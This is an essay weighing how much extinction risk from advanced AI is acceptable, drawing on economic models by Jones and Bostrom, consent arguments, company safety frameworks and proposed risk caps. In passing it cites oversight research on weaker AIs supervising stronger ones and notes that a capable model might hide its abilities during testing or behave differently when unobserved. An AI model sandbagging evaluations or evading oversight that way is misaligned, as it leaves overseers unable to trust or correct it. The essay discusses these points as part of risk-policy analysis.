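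The comparison therefore can't prove that AI companies are exceeding a safe limit. But the lack of data doesn't help their case, since a company with no failure data for a new reactor would not get a licence to run it.

### Compton's three in a million

One extinction risk reportedly had a numerical limit. In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that its heat might start a runaway nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, later discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported in a 1959 magazine article that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

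There are good reasons to doubt the figure, which doesn't appear in Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956). He wrote there that nobody should make the bombs unless the physicists firmly concluded that the bombs could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, later insisted that there had never been any chance of ignition. The physicists' surviving report compares the energy a reaction in the air would release with the energy it would lose, and gives no probability. Some later accounts change Buck's number to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

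In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) tells the story of that report as a warning. He notes that it found ignition very unlikely but ended by calling further work "highly desirable", and says the project went ahead despite this doubt. However, the report is dated 1946, the year after the first test, so its last sentence doesn't show how sure the physicists were beforehand. Häggström's modern parallel is GPT-4, which OpenAI released after reporting that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, but that more research was needed.

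Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, want AI developers to calculate such risks before taking them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which they wrote with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, describes how a developer could do this with a mathematical model of the world in which the AI will act, a precise definition of the outcomes to avoid, and a verifier that either proves the AI will avoid those outcomes or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't. This could work for a system that controls a power station, but nobody has a good enough model of the world for a chatbot that talks to millions of people. A proof based on a faulty model could be badly wrong.

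Tegmark's "Compton constant", also named after Compton, is the probability that a race to build AGI ends with humanity losing control of the Earth. He puts it above 90%. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with three colleagues at MIT, tested how well weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for malicious computer code. When the stronger side was 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating scale, the supervisor succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate and no more than 14% in the other games. This is evidence that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability grows. Turning it into a probability of losing control requires assumptions about how large the gap will be, what goals the AI will have and which other safeguards will exist.

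### Risking extinction for faster growth

A limit on risk alone ignores what people would gain by taking that risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should use an AI that makes them rapidly richer but might kill them all. In his main example, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. He says he made up the risk figures.

Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and 10% growth more than makes up for it. In Jones's model, people should keep using the AI until:

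δ × v = g

Here δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which economists write as γ (gamma). The higher γ is, the faster extra money loses its value.

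| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, even for billionaires, so there is always more to gain from taking the risk. When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, and even infinite wealth would add only modestly to the well-being Americans already have. *The A.I. Dilemma* is best known for its one-in-three result, which depends entirely on setting γ to 1. Jones himself calls the result "surprising" in *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute.

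*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same pattern in a model where the danger builds up as the economy grows. When γ is above 1, a planner acting in everyone's interest should accept very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth.

The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which is more than the 10% gain, so people should never switch the AI on at any of the three values of γ. The cutoff is about 1.7% a year (10 ÷ 6). With γ at 1, an expert who puts the yearly risk at 1% should favour forty years of use, while one who puts it at 2% should favour none.

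Jones also compares growth from AI with no growth at all. If the economy would have grown by 2% a year anyway, AI adds only 8 percentage points, and the dividing line falls to about 1.3%.

He finds an important exception to the cautious results when AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives. People may then rationally accept a large risk of extinction even when γ is 2 or more, because extra money quickly loses its value as people get richer, while extra years of life can directly make up for the years they might lose.

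### What delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) builds his case on those extra years. He considers only people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and leaves aside the huge number of future people in his earlier work. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

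His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. With x as the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give 33%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that Bostrom thinks superintelligence is worth pursuing even if there is a "non-zero chance" that it kills the species (*Import AI 445*, 2026). Few readers would guess from that phrase that the chance could be as high as 97%.

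Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should launch at 97%, because waiting might make the launch safer. In his next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people continue to die of other causes. His formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The table applies the formula to several cases.

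| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% or less | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% or less | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

In the middle row, once the risk is down to 19%, another year of research would reduce it by only about two percentage points, which is about the same as the waiting person's chance of dying of something else that year. In the top row, research is so slow that waiting isn't worth it.

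This model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a death rate of one in 40 a year, or 200 million people, but most people alive today will die much later. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. Putting 0.8% into the formula lowers the middle row's threshold from 19% to about 6%. The threshold would rise again as today's population aged.

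In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best launch date is usually later for people who care less about the distant future, and earlier for those who expect life after superintelligence to be much better. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. He therefore advises moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

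He assumes that people are only mildly reluctant to gamble with their lives. At the level of reluctance he takes from health economics, and with no discounting of later years, a person would accept a 40% chance of dying today in return for doubling the rest of their life. Many people would refuse that offer. Someone much more cautious would accept only a far smaller risk, just as Jones's answer falls from 33% to 4% when γ rises from 1 to 2.

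Delays also carry risks that the formulas leave out. Bostrom worries that an early pause could seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. Work might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Chips could keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden leap in AI capabilities when it ended. These dangers depend on how governments arrange a pause, so they are stronger objections to a badly designed pause than to pausing in general. In a note on the version he posted online, Bostrom says that choosing a timeline would also require considering important factors he hasn't covered.

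The acceptable risk depends partly on future generations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares a one-off risk from AI with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits to deploy AI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept a higher risk than would be best for humanity, so making AI safer may encourage some of them to launch it sooner.

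### Who may take the gamble?

Bostrom's surgery comparison has a serious weakness, because a patient agrees to her own operation, while a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone without their consent. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a drawbridge as it opens, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Even this driver asks the passengers first. British safety rules make a similar distinction when they allow workers ten times the risk they allow the public.

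In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and for counting years of life while largely ignoring what people want, which for many includes the survival of later generations. Häggström thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but he doesn't need one for his broader point that someone may refuse a gamble that would lengthen her life on average, and that a doctor would have to respect her refusal.

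Averages can also hide who benefits. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. The average would rise from 40 years to 56, but hardly anyone would call the launch acceptable.

Even when everyone faces the same danger, some people have more reason to accept it than others. Suppose AI would add 20 years to every life. By Bostrom's formula, a 90-year-old with four years left should accept up to an 83% chance of immediate death, while a ten-year-old with 70 years left should accept no more than 22%. Bostrom says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would also favour launching earlier.

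In Jones's model, the acceptable risk also depends on income. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept at most 0.8%. The people who run AI companies are rich, so by this reasoning they should be unusually cautious. In a later set of slides, Jones (2025) suggests that entrepreneurs may be less averse to risk than other people.

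Nobody could get the consent of all eight billion people, and giving each of them a veto would amount to a ban. Häggström thinks that would go too far, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. No existing institution could hold such a vote, and a majority might still risk the lives of everyone who voted against.

Supporters of a launch can reply that a ban is also imposed without consent, on sick people whom AI might have saved. That loss is real, but imposing a ban is not equivalent to imposing a launch. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, even to save several others. A ban would leave people with the risks they already face, and a later government could lift it, but nobody could reverse an extinction.

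In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said how much risk he would accept himself. As Häggström recounts, he called this number his "Faust parameter" and set it at 2%. Below that, he thinks the danger from AI would not be a good enough reason to stop, because AI might protect humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. After 35 releases with a 2% risk each, the chance of extinction would be just over half:

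1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

Competition could raise the accepted risk further. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning that officials who fear falling behind a rival may tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. If two governments each did so, people in every other country would face both risks without a say in either.

### Company rules and the European code

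AI companies mostly avoid stating an acceptable probability. Their safety frameworks focus on what a model can do. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, under which the company tested models for dangerous abilities in four areas:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- persuasion
- acting autonomously

OpenAI gave each of four areas a risk level of Low, Medium, High or Critical, and the highest level in any area determined what the company could do with the model. Anthropic and Google have similar frameworks.

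Testing a model's abilities is a sensible place to start, because they are easier to test than the probability of a catastrophe. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would get the same grade whether the chance of anyone doing so was one in ten or one in a million. Häggström also points out that tests can't cover every situation a model will meet, and that a capable model might hide its abilities during testing.

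When companies do describe the remaining risk, they tend to use words rather than numbers. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on the model's safety tests, and "low" in the card for Opus 5.5. The second risk is presumably higher, but readers can't tell whether it is twice or a hundred times as high, or whether either risk would be acceptable in a chemical plant.

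Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must decide in advance how they will judge whether a "systemic risk", such as a loss of control, is acceptable. They must define measurable levels of risk, based on a model's capabilities, and leave a margin for error. Estimates of probability are optional. If the risk is unacceptable, they must not go ahead until they have reduced it. The Code doesn't set the acceptable level itself, so two companies could follow the same procedure and accept very different risks.

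### What a numerical limit would need

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested, as an example, a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors (Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). A company that stayed exactly at the cap for a year would create a risk of about 11%, more than 1,100 times the British limit for a member of the public. Six such companies would together create a risk of about 51%. In the group's worked example without any limit, the chance of losing control within about 18 months is 75%, which makes the proposal look less reckless.

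A usable limit would have to specify the event, the period, and whether it applied to one model, one company or the whole industry. Suppose a government allowed AI as a whole a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction each year. If five companies shared this risk equally and each released four models a year, each release could carry a risk of only 1 in 200,000. Aviation authorities similarly divided their total allowed risk among a hundred possible failures.

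Companies would then need evidence that they were within the limit. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 200,000 attempts, a tester needs about 600,000 attempts without a failure. Computers could run that many tests, but the tests would have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave as it does when nobody is testing it. Even then, the result would cover only one safeguard, and assessors would still have to estimate how often its failure would lead to a catastrophe.

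The law would also have to specify whose estimate counts. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, a regulator who trusted the median superforecaster would let development continue, while one who trusted Hubinger would stop it. A rule could use the average of a panel's estimates or the highest credible one, but lawmakers would have to choose between them before the panel met, so that neither side could pick the method that gave the answer it wanted.

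Finally, a government would need to know whether companies could meet the limit without an unacceptable delay. Gan models this for one company, basing the main figures on the AI Futures Project's judgements. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the government allows up to 12 months of delay because a rival would catch up after that. Without further safety work, the risk from the last system would be about 57 times the monthly cap, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take about three months.

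The company could do the safety research first and then develop its models at the usual pace, using the extra computing power that had become available in the meantime. If safety research were just productive enough for this plan to meet both the monthly cap and the one-year limit on delay, the total risk would fall from 75% to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could meet both limits. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so a government that promised to meet both limits could not yet know whether it could keep both promises.
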